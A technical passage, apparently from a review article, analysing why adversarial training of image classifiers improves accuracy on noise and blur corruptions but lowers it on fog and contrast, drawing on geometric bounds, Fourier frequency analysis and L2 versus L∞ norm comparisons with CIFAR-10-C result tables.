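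Individual images vary more. For one CIFAR-10 picture, noise at σ = 0.04 produced the label "frog" 0.21% of the time. The formula puts the nearest such error at about 0.11 (the paper prints 0.081), and PGD found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any label found an error 0.024 away. If the boundary there were flat, about 38% of noisy copies would be wrong, but Ford and colleagues don't give the panda's overall error rate. They also include cross-sections of image space in which the boundary looks far from straight.

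Failed defences provide further evidence for the link. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression of the input and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences hid the gradient from attackers without removing the nearby errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The geometric account predicts this result, because the defences had not moved the boundary.

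### A bound for classifiers of any shape

The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes no assumption about the classifier at all. Let a classifier get a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, with μ below one half. Then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

and the two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space. The reasoning resembles the old problem of fencing a given area with the shortest fence, which a circle solves. Here the area becomes the probability that noise lands on an error, and the fence becomes the layer of points within a small distance of one. For a given probability, a half-space has the thinnest such layer in terms of probability, so any other shape leaves more noisy images close to an error. In the earlier example, with 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies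 lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network.

A network can therefore keep errors far from most noisy images only by making very few errors in noise. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance to an error by running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies per test image. All five networks they examined were already close to the limit, so they could increase this distance substantially only by making fewer errors in noise.

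Adversarial training, however, attacks clean images, while the inequality concerns noisy ones. A classifier that is right everywhere within 0.2 of each clean image and wrong everywhere else would have perfect adversarial accuracy at a radius of 0.1, yet it would fail on practically every noisy image in CIFAR-10-C without violating the inequality. The case for adversarial training therefore still depends on the boundaries being roughly flat between the clean image and the noise, which has been observed in particular networks but not proved in general.

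On MNIST that assumption fails, because adversarial training moves the nearest error farther away but makes errors more common beyond it. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, Ford and colleagues measured 78.2% accuracy for the adversarially trained digit network from Mądry's group and 96.9% for an ordinary one. With pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The likely reason is that the adversarially trained network rounds pixels at about 0.5, which stops small attacks but not this noise. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 exceeds 0.5 in a given direction about 5% of the time, which would flip about 37 of the 784 pixels, and rounding turns each flip into a full-strength error.

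### Training on random noise instead

If the benefit comes from robustness to noise, training directly on noise might be a simpler way to get it. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with noise training on CIFAR-10, using the same ResNet-18 and tuning the strength of each method separately. They also tested gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. In this table, the columns for noise and for the other corruptions are averages of the accuracies they report for each corruption.

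| Training | Clean accuracy | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 93.4% | 69.6% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |

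Adversarial training scored 2.9 points higher than training with Gaussian noise on every image, even though only the second method trained on the noise used in the test. Kireev and colleagues propose that the noise-trained network shows σ-overfitting, meaning it does well only near the noise level of its training. Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions has an almost constant length. At σ = 0.05, the best level for training with noise on every image, the length is about 2.77 and varies by little more than one percent. The training images therefore lie in a thin shell around each original photograph. Training includes nothing inside the shell, including the photograph itself, so a low average loss on the shell does not guarantee a low loss inside it.

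To look for this, they added noise at levels from 0 to 0.1 to 1,000 test images and plotted the average loss. For the network trained with noise at 0.05 on every image, the loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on weaker noise than on the noise it was trained on. The adversarially trained network showed no such dip. Leaving half of each batch clean, a scheme from Rusak and colleagues, largely removed the problem even with noise twice as strong, and raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%.

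The half-noisy network was 1.6 points better overall than the adversarially trained one, so these results don't show that worst-case training beats random noise. As the table shows, this lead comes entirely from the three noise corruptions, one of which the half-noisy network had trained on. The two methods are level on the other twelve. Adversarial training reaches that level without using a test corruption, has slightly better clean accuracy, and doesn't require choosing a share of clean images.

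It is less certain why adversarial training avoids σ-overfitting. One possible reason is that its objective limits the worst loss anywhere in the ball, including at the centre, while Gaussian augmentation limits only the average loss on the shell. But the one-step L2 attack in these experiments also moves every training image by a fixed length, so the network never sees the clean version. The more important difference may be that the attack has length 0.1 and the Gaussian noise 2.77, so a network that does well on the attacked image is unlikely to do badly on the nearby original. Kireev and colleagues consider this likely but did not test it separately. Training with random noise of length 0.1 and with attacks of length 2.77 would help to separate the effect of length from that of direction.

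On ImageNet-100, by contrast, adding noise to half the images gave 55.2% corruption accuracy, well above the 48.4% of L2 adversarial training, although clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. Adding noise to every image gave at best 46.7%, slightly worse than standard training. That was with the weakest noise tested, σ = 0.001, or about a quarter of one 8-bit step. Kireev and colleagues attribute this result to σ-overfitting too, but a drop of 0.8 points from such faint noise might partly be variation between runs. The evidence for σ-overfitting is clearer with stronger noise, where the loss again had a sharp minimum near the training level. Leaving half the images clean didn't fully prevent this, since the loss at σ = 0.2 was still about 1.6 times that at 0.45.

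*Training Image Derivatives* (2023) reports the same weakness in networks trained with noise at σ = 0.055, which overfitted to that noise level. As the networks got larger, their training error on noisy inputs fell slowly, while their error on clean test images and at other noise levels rose.

Ford and colleagues chose noise levels at random, so some of their training examples were nearly clean. With an Inception v3 network on ImageNet-C, their scheme gained 3.9 points over their standard model. Rusak and colleagues gained 7.9 points with the same architecture when they left half the images clean and added noise with a fixed σ of 0.4 to the rest, but they also started from a trained network, so the mixing scheme may not explain the whole gain. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, insert occasional noisy epochs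 between clean ones. They report better accuracy on both clean and corrupted images than with clean training alone.

### How far a smoother loss explains the gain

A simpler explanation would be that all these methods just flatten the loss around each training image. For a very small change δ, the loss is approximately L(x) + δ·∇L(x), where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The worst δ of length ε points along the gradient, which gives

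max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₂.

To first order, then, L2 adversarial training is standard training plus a penalty on the length of the gradient. For random noise the first-order term averages to zero, because each change is as likely as its opposite. Wiemann and colleagues derive the next term:

average of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and its trace Tr(H) adds up the curvature along each pixel value. Kireev and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop that training with sufficiently weak noise also amounts to gradient regularisation. If this were the whole explanation, penalising the gradient directly should work about as well as either method.

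Gradient regularisation produced less than half the gain of adversarial training, reaching 78.3% corruption accuracy at its best strength (78.8% in the paper's breakdown by severity). Nearly all of its gain was on noise, where accuracy rose by almost 17 points, compared with 0.4 points on the other corruptions. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.01, where the first-order approximation should be most accurate, reached almost the same accuracy overall, 78.2%. The further rise to 83.4% at a radius of 0.1 presumably depends on how the gradient changes between the clean image and the attacked one, which penalising the gradient only at the clean image doesn't control.

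This conclusion may depend on the network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions applied between layers. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Wang, 2024) found that gradient regularisation works much better when these are smooth than when they have kinks, as the ReLU functions of a standard ResNet-18 do. On ImageNet, with vision transformers that use smooth activations, it reached 52% adversarial accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Wang measured resistance to attacks and not corruption accuracy, so the result doesn't show that gradient regularisation would catch up on blur or fog. Still, the CIFAR-10 comparison is evidence against gradient regularisation in a ReLU network, and may be weaker evidence against smoothing in general.

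### Blur, weather and compression

The half-space argument works for noise because noise has no preferred direction. Any change pushes an image across a flat boundary when its component towards the boundary is longer than d. For a random direction in CIFAR-10, this component is typically about 1/55 of the total length. If fog acted like a random direction, fog of length 10.2 would push the image only 0.18 towards the boundary, and a radius of 0.1 would be on a sensible scale.

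Unlike random noise, fog changes each picture in a structured way, and the classifier may be unusually sensitive to that structure or hardly sensitive at all. The most severe brightness change moves an image more than twice as far as the most severe Gaussian noise, yet the standard network is far more accurate on brightened images than on noisy ones. For elastic transformation, the distance even shrinks as severity increases. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 lowered accuracy on fog from 88.5% to 77.5%, whereas a larger distance to the decision boundary should have raised it if fog behaved like noise.

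Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between random noise and a full attack, and showed that the protection from high dimension can weaken quickly. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions, about 31 in CIFAR-10, needs a change only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker needs. A corruption that partly lines up with the directions a classifier relies on could likewise do much more damage than random noise of the same length.

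No comparable theorem exists for most of the benchmark. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that L2 robustness gives a lower bound only for noise that is equally strong in every direction. For most common corruptions, researchers have no mathematical description of the set of possible changes, so they cannot calculate a worst case. Ford and colleagues call the relationship more complicated for corruptions other than noise, and Kireev and colleagues say only that a similar mechanism may apply.

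The analogy is more plausible for some corruptions than for others. JPEG compression scatters small errors over much of the picture, somewhat as noise does, and accuracy on it rose from 79.3% to 90.2%. Blur removes fine detail, so any explanation of its effect has to involve which details the network uses. A direct test would measure how much of each corruption points towards the decision boundary, before and after adversarial training. If that component shrinks for blur, or grows more slowly than the distance to the boundary, the geometric account would extend beyond noise.

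## Which corruptions gain and which lose

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.1 raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points, but the changes for individual corruptions ranged from a gain of 36 points to a loss of 13. Kireev and colleagues published their ResNet-18's accuracy on each corruption at nine radii. This table shows the results at four of those radii, and the radius at which accuracy on each corruption peaked.

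| Corruption | Radius 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 0.2 |
| Shot noise | 60.1% | 70.6% | 86.4% | 85.1% | 0.15 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 0.5 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 0.15 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 0.08 |
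| Zoom blur | 79.7% | 81.9% | 86.0% | 82.7% | 0.1 |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 0.05 and 0.08 |
| Snow | 82.8% | 84.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% | 0.08 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 0.1 |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 0.1 |
| Elastic transformation | 84.4% | 85.7% | 86.9% | 82.4% | 0.05 and 0.08 |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 0 |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 0 |
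| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 0 |

The snow row contains a correction. The paper's table of radii lists 84.7% at radius 0 and 82.8% at 0.01, but another of its tables gives 82.8% for standard training, which is radius 0. The two entries are probably swapped, because exchanging them brings both column averages within 0.1 points of the printed averages.

At a radius of 0.1, accuracy rises on twelve corruptions and falls on three. It falls by 1.3 points on brightness, about the same as on clean images (1.5 points), but by 11.0 points on fog and 12.9 on contrast. Accuracy on fog and contrast already falls at a radius of 0.01, where accuracy on brightness has hardly changed.

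The best radius differs by a factor of ten between frost and impulse noise. But most of the curves are flat near their peaks, so differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbouring radii mean little. If each corruption had its own best radius, the average would be about 86.0%, against 83.4% with a single radius of 0.1. Nearly two thirds of that gain would come from using standard training for fog and contrast. Most of the rest would come from larger radii for impulse noise and frosted glass, which at 0.1 are each more than four points below their peaks.

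### The share of the gain that comes from noise

The three noise corruptions account for about two thirds of the average gain at a radius of 0.1. That figure and this table were calculated from the per-corruption results, using 82.8% for snow at radius 0.

| L2 radius | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 | 63.0% | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 74.7% | 83.7% |
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
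| 0.2 | 83.4% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 78.5% |

When noise corruptions are excluded, the gain at a radius of 0.1 is 3.7 points, and a radius of 0.05 achieves nearly all of it. Noise is therefore the main reason the overall average peaks at 0.1 rather than 0.05. At the RobustBench radius of 0.5, excluding noise turns a 4.8-point gain over standard training into a 1.6-point loss.

The 3.7-point gain is an average over corruptions that moved in opposite directions. Accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on fog and contrast and rose by an average of 6.9 points on the other ten. If accuracy on fog and contrast had stayed the same as under standard training, overall corruption accuracy at 0.1 would have been 85.0%.

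Averaging by group can hide these losses too. Kireev and colleagues report that adversarial training improved all four groups of corruptions. But under the benchmark's own grouping, the weather average in their results falls slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the loss on fog cancels the gains on snow and frost. They may have grouped the corruptions differently.

Adversarial training can improve one summary measure while worsening another. Mean corruption error gives extra weight to losses on easy corruptions, where the reference network makes few errors. With the standard network as the reference instead of AlexNet, it is about 0.80 at a radius of 0.1, an improvement over standard training. At a radius of 0.5 it is about 1.10, or 10% worse than standard training, although average accuracy is higher. Much of the increase comes from fog, where the error rate rises from 11.5% to 38.5%.

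*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports the same disagreement for an adversarially trained wide ResNet. Its average accuracy was 3.7 points higher than the standard network's, but its mean corruption error was 8% worse.

### Fog and contrast at each severity

Adversarial training usually helps more as corruptions become more severe, but on fog and contrast it hurts more. Ford and colleagues measured both at every severity for the network that Mądry's group had trained at 8/255 in L∞. On the mildest contrast change, this network was 86.7% accurate and a standard network 94.7%, about the same gap as on clean images. On the most severe, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate and the standard one 85.7%. The gap on fog grew similarly, from 8 points to 32. Lower clean accuracy can therefore explain the loss at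 mild severities but only a small part of it at high ones.

The average loss on contrast is less certain because the standard networks differ. Ford and colleagues' network reached 92.2%, but Yin and colleagues measured only 82.3% with the same architecture. The 8/255 network reached 77.0%, which is 15 points below the first and 5 below the second. On fog, the two standard networks agree to within half a point, and the 8/255 network scores about 17 points below both.

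ImageNet-C can hide such losses because its released files are JPEGs, so every corrupted image also has compression artifacts. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on Gaussian noise on both the released files and corruptions applied in memory. Noise training lowered average accuracy by about six points on both fog and contrast when the corruptions were applied in memory, but by at most 0.2 points on the released files. Evidently, noise training helped with the compression artifacts, which offset the loss on fog and contrast. The same could happen with adversarial training, which also helps with JPEG artifacts, so a small fog loss on the released ImageNet-C files is weak evidence that a method handles fog well. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

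### Images as sums of waves

Yin and colleagues give the main explanation for this pattern of gains and losses. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of stripes with its own direction and spacing. Low-frequency waves have broad stripes and carry smooth shading and large shapes, while high-frequency waves have narrow stripes and carry edges and fine texture.

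In a row of four pixels, the lowest-frequency wave is (½, ½, ½, ½) and the highest is (½, −½, ½, −½). Suppose a corruption changes the four pixels by (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). This change is 0.4 times the first wave plus 0.2 times the second. The energy of each part is its coefficient squared, so the low-frequency energy is 0.16 and the high-frequency energy is 0.04. They add up to 0.20, which equals the sum of the squared pixel changes. The high-frequency share is therefore 0.04/0.20, or 20%.

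Yin and colleagues calculated this share for the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Here X is the clean image, C(X) is the corrupted one, and H is a filter that removes the lowest frequencies. The share is an average over images and severities. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so its share is high compared with a natural photograph's. Blur also has a high share, because it mostly changes fine detail. Fog and contrast mostly change low frequencies.

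To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, they added one wave at a time to the test images:

X′ = X + r · v · U

U is a single wave scaled to an L2 norm of 1, v sets the size of the change, and r is randomly +1 or −1. On CIFAR-10 they set v to 4, about the size of medium-severity Gaussian noise and 40 times the best training radius. They measured the error rate on 1,000 images for every wave and plotted the results as a heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

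The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network and one trained with Gaussian augmentation made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but more than the standard network at the very lowest. A second test used random noise with an L2 norm of 8, filtered to a chosen range of frequencies. The standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others when the noise contained only the nine lowest frequencies, but did much worse than both when it contained only high frequencies.

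On the real corruptions, too, both kinds of training tended to raise accuracy when the corruption had a large high-frequency share and lower it when that share was small. Yin and colleagues also trained a network, without noise or attacks, behind a filter that let only low frequencies through. Its accuracy rose on noise and blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. This result is good evidence for their account, because the filter produced a similar trade-off by changing only the frequencies available to the network.

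Adversarial training probably pushes networks towards low frequencies because photographs have so little energy at high ones. A perturbation of length 0.1 can mask a wave that contributes 0.05 to the picture, but it hardly affects one that contributes 10, so a network trained to withstand such perturbations does better to rely on the strong, low-frequency waves. Consistent with this, when Yin and colleagues attacked a standard network, the perturbations spread over all frequencies, but when they attacked an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, much like natural images.

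Later measurements support this shift. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples do most of the harm to standard models, while the low and middle frequencies do most of the harm to robust models. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity with the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, which gives how quickly the loss rises as each frequency component grows. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets they tested.

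Standard networks varied more. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on ImageNet were most sensitive to middle frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) likewise found that a standard vision transformer relied less on high frequencies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This difference may partly explain why adversarial training gains so much less on ImageNet-100, since a standard network that already depends less on fine detail would benefit less from reducing that dependence. None of these papers tested that explanation.

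### Evidence against a simple frequency account

Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate on fog, even though fog also changes low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at every frequency matched that of the fog corruption. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst. The heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves, so this kind of robustness doesn't carry over to fog.

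They suggest that the cause is an asymmetry in natural images. Most of a photograph's content is low-frequency, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones. Fog noise is also a poor imitation of fog. It matches the amplitude of each frequency but not the phase, so it produces random smooth blotches rather than a pale haze over the scene.

The results for other low-frequency corruptions don't fit a simple account either. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) groups frost and brightness with fog and contrast because all four change mainly low frequencies. At a radius of 0.1, adversarial training caused a large loss of accuracy only on fog and contrast. It raised accuracy on frost by 6.3 points and lowered accuracy on brightness by no more than on clean images.

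A more direct test is to push a network towards low frequencies without adversarial training. Krishnamachari and colleagues did this with a penalty on the share of the gradient's energy at middle and high frequencies. They trained a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes and tested it at the second severity:

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 59.2% |
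| L2 adversarial, radius 3 | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 58.4% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal sensitivity to all frequencies | 88.5% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 65.8% |

Adversarial training lost 31 points on fog and 22 on contrast, but less than three on clean images. The network with the low-frequency penalty gained slightly on fog and clearly on contrast, although it too was most sensitive to low frequencies. A weaker version of the penalty lost 1.1 points on fog, so the fog gain is not reliable, but neither version lost nearly as much as adversarial training. The experiment used only one adversarial radius, which allows about four times as much change per pixel value as a radius of 0.1 does on CIFAR-10.

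Other attempts to bias networks directly have had mixed results. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) found that, on four datasets, a low-frequency bias helped against attacks and high-frequency corruptions but hurt against low-frequency ones, which is close to the original account. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) found that a method favouring low frequencies lost only 1.9 points on fog and 1.2 on contrast on CIFAR-10-C. A low-frequency bias may well contribute to the losses from adversarial training, but its effect in these last two experiments was much too small to account for them.

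*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) found that filtering images to bias networks towards certain frequencies did not cleanly change which frequencies the networks relied on, and did not make them more robust to attacks. A preference for low frequencies is therefore probably more a by-product of adversarial robustness than its cause.

The arithmetic of contrast suggests another explanation. Lowering the contrast replaces each pixel value x with

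m + c(x − m),

where m is the average of the image and c is below 1. The change is −(1 − c)(x − m), which has the same mix of frequencies as the picture itself, so a measurement of the change classes it as low-frequency. But every wave in the picture, broad or fine, shrinks by the same factor c. At c = 0.2, all the visual evidence is a fifth as strong as before.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and an image with very low contrast differs only slightly from plain grey. On this view, the network does badly on such images because it has learned to ignore weak patterns, whatever their frequency. The same reasoning would apply to fog, which also reduces contrast.

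Some indirect evidence fits the idea that lower overall sensitivity, rather than a change in frequency profile, reduces accuracy on fog and contrast. Gradient regularisation reduces sensitivity without targeting particular frequencies, and in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues it lowered accuracy on fog from 88.5% to 83.1% and on contrast from 76.4% to 68.1%. The penalty that Krishnamachari and colleagues used constrains only how the gradient's energy is divided between frequencies, not its total size, and it caused no similar drops. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (2020) also observed that convolution filters respond weakly to images with low-frequency corruptions. A proper test would compare networks with the same frequency profile but different overall sensitivity, and networks with the same overall sensitivity but different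 frequency profiles.

Papers differ on which corruptions they call "low-frequency". *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* counts blur as low-frequency because blur leaves only low frequencies behind. Yin and colleagues class most blurs as high-frequency because the high frequencies are the ones that change. Both descriptions are correct, and both imply that a network that relies on low frequencies should cope well with blur. For the contrast corruption, knowing which frequencies change is much less informative.

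### Repairing the losses

Networks can do much better on fog and contrast than standard training achieves, so the losses don't reflect a limit of the benchmark. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an earlier group had tuned for clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast operations to avoid overlap with the test. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast, and the average over all corruptions rose from 77.3% to 86.1%. The contrast gain may partly come from remaining operations that also alter contrast. AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, and they include automatic contrast adjustment and histogram equalisation.

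Training on a variety of corruptions alone helps less with fog. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the available corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose to 90.2% on contrast and from 56.8% to 85.0% on frosted glass blur, but on fog it reached only 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for the standard network.

Training on contrast changes seems to help with fog. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned an AugMix network for ImageNet-100 on images with altered contrast. Error on fog, frost and brightness fell and clean error stayed at 11.8%, but error on blur rose. They contrast this with the fog-noise experiment, where training on low-frequency noise increased error on fog. The difference would make sense if weak signals are the problem, because changing the contrast trains the network on faint images and adding fog noise does not.

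Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise and blur had the opposite effect, lowering error on high-frequency corruptions and raising it on low-frequency ones. Saikia and colleagues then averaged the predictions of one network of each kind. They gave the high-frequency network an extra penalty that smooths the output of its first layer. The pair had an average corruption error of 25.9% and a clean error of 11.7%, compared with 29.0% and 11.0% for two networks that had each trained on all the augmentations without that penalty. All these figures benefit from training on noise and contrast, which are in the test set, and running a pair takes twice as much compute as running a single network.

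Another approach is to spread a network's sensitivity over more frequencies. One version of Krishnamachari and colleagues' penalty encourages equal sensitivity to all frequencies. In their experiment, it gave the best results on fog and contrast, 15 and 12 points above standard training, and raised clean accuracy by almost four points. The experiment used only 25 classes, so it is hard to know how much of this would carry over to full ImageNet. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changes the order of training instead, starting with low-frequency images and adding fine detail later. The resulting models were more robust to low-frequency corruptions but more sensitive to high-frequency ones, the reverse of what adversarial training does.

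How much accuracy a corruption removes also depends on the images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. Standard networks on these tasks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, and even the mildest fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing those frequencies from the training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where standard networks use a more balanced range of frequencies, mild fog did little harm. Şirin and colleagues did not test adversarial training, but a method that pushes networks further towards low frequencies looks risky for such texture-based tasks if fog or haze is likely.

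There is less evidence on whether these repairs work together with adversarial training. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp, which trains on both clean and attacked images, kept accuracy on fog at 88.2%, almost as high as standard training, but accuracy on contrast still fell to 68.6%. They also combined L2 adversarial training with AugMix but report only the average over all corruptions, so the effect on fog and contrast is unknown. Breaking that result down by corruption would be an easy first check. Another experiment would be to average the predictions of a network trained at a radius of 0.1 with those of one fine-tuned on contrast changes, which should be strongest where the adversarially trained network is weakest.

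## How the choice of norm changes the result

In the sweeps by Kireev and colleagues, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 79.4% corruption accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 73.8% at an L∞ radius of 8/255, the two customary settings. These settings differ in more than the norm, because the L∞ radius also allows much larger changes to the image. When each norm is used at its own best radius, the gap shrinks from 5.6 points to 0.7.

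### Converting a radius between norms

For any change δ to an image with d pixel values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The L2 and L∞ norms of a perturbation are equal when only one value changes, but the L2 norm is √d times as large when all d values change by the same amount. An L∞ radius of ε therefore allows an L2 norm of up to ε√d. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this bound to extend a theory of L2 attacks to L∞ attacks.

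| Images | Pixel values | L∞ radius | L2 length it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

One-step L∞ training uses nearly all of this length because FGSM moves almost every value by the full ε. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which studies networks as models of the brain, converts 3/255 on 224-pixel images to a length of about 5 in the same way. It reports that its L2 and L∞ attacks were approximately equal in practice.

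At the usual radii, L∞ training on CIFAR-10 allows changes about 3.5 times as long as L2 training does. On ImageNet, *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) paired 4/255 in L∞ with 4 in L2, which makes the L∞ changes only about 1.5 times as long. Comparing norms at such radii therefore also changes the perturbation size, by an amount that depends on the dataset.

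Most of the difference between the norms disappears when their perturbations are matched in length. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training with a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images, and L2 training with a radius of 0.2, which is nearly the same length, gave 82.9%.

The factor √d is only a rough guide, because neither set of allowed changes contains the other. An L2 radius of 0.1 lets a single value change by about 25 steps on the 8-bit scale, while an L∞ radius of 1/255 lets it change by only one. But if every value changes by one step, the L2 length of the change is 0.22, more than twice the L2 limit. The conversion can help decide which radii to search, but each norm needs its own search.

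Even within one norm, two attacks with the same radius can change an image by different amounts. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared two attacks with the same L∞ limit on small MNIST networks. One was FGSM, and the other rescales the gradient so that its largest entry equals ε, which moves most pixels by less than ε. At the same radius, an undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and only 5.5 under the rescaled gradient. Networks trained on the rescaled gradient looked the most robust when tested with that attack, but at the largest radius they lost 72.1 points under FGSM, compared with 32.6 for networks trained on FGSM.

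### What each norm does to a linear classifier

Apart from size, the norms also differ in the kind of classifier they favour, and in the linear case it is possible to work out exactly how. Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b and predicts one of two classes from its sign. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the margin is

m = y(w·x + b),

which is positive when the prediction is right. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, and the attacker wants this term to be as negative as possible.

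Under an L2 limit, the best attack points straight against the weights and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can treat each value separately and move it by ε in the harmful direction. Value i then costs ε|wᵢ|, and the total cost is ε‖w‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with a smaller margin:

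- L2 training uses m − ε‖w‖₂.
- L∞ training uses m − ε‖w‖₁.

An image with margin m lies at distance m/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so the earlier half-space formula gives it an error rate of Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖₂)) in Gaussian noise. L2 training therefore acts directly on the norm that determines errors in noise, while L∞ training acts on a different norm.

Take an image with just two values, (1/6, 1/8), and the label +1. Classifier A has weights (3, 4), classifier B has weights (6, 0), and both have b = 0. Both give this image a margin of exactly 1. With ε and σ set to 0.1, the results are:

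| Classifier | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₁ | Margin after L2 attack | Margin after L∞ attack | Error in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.8% |

L2 training selects A, and L∞ training selects B. B does not use the second value, so an L∞ attacker has only one value to exploit. However, B makes about twice as many errors as A under noise.

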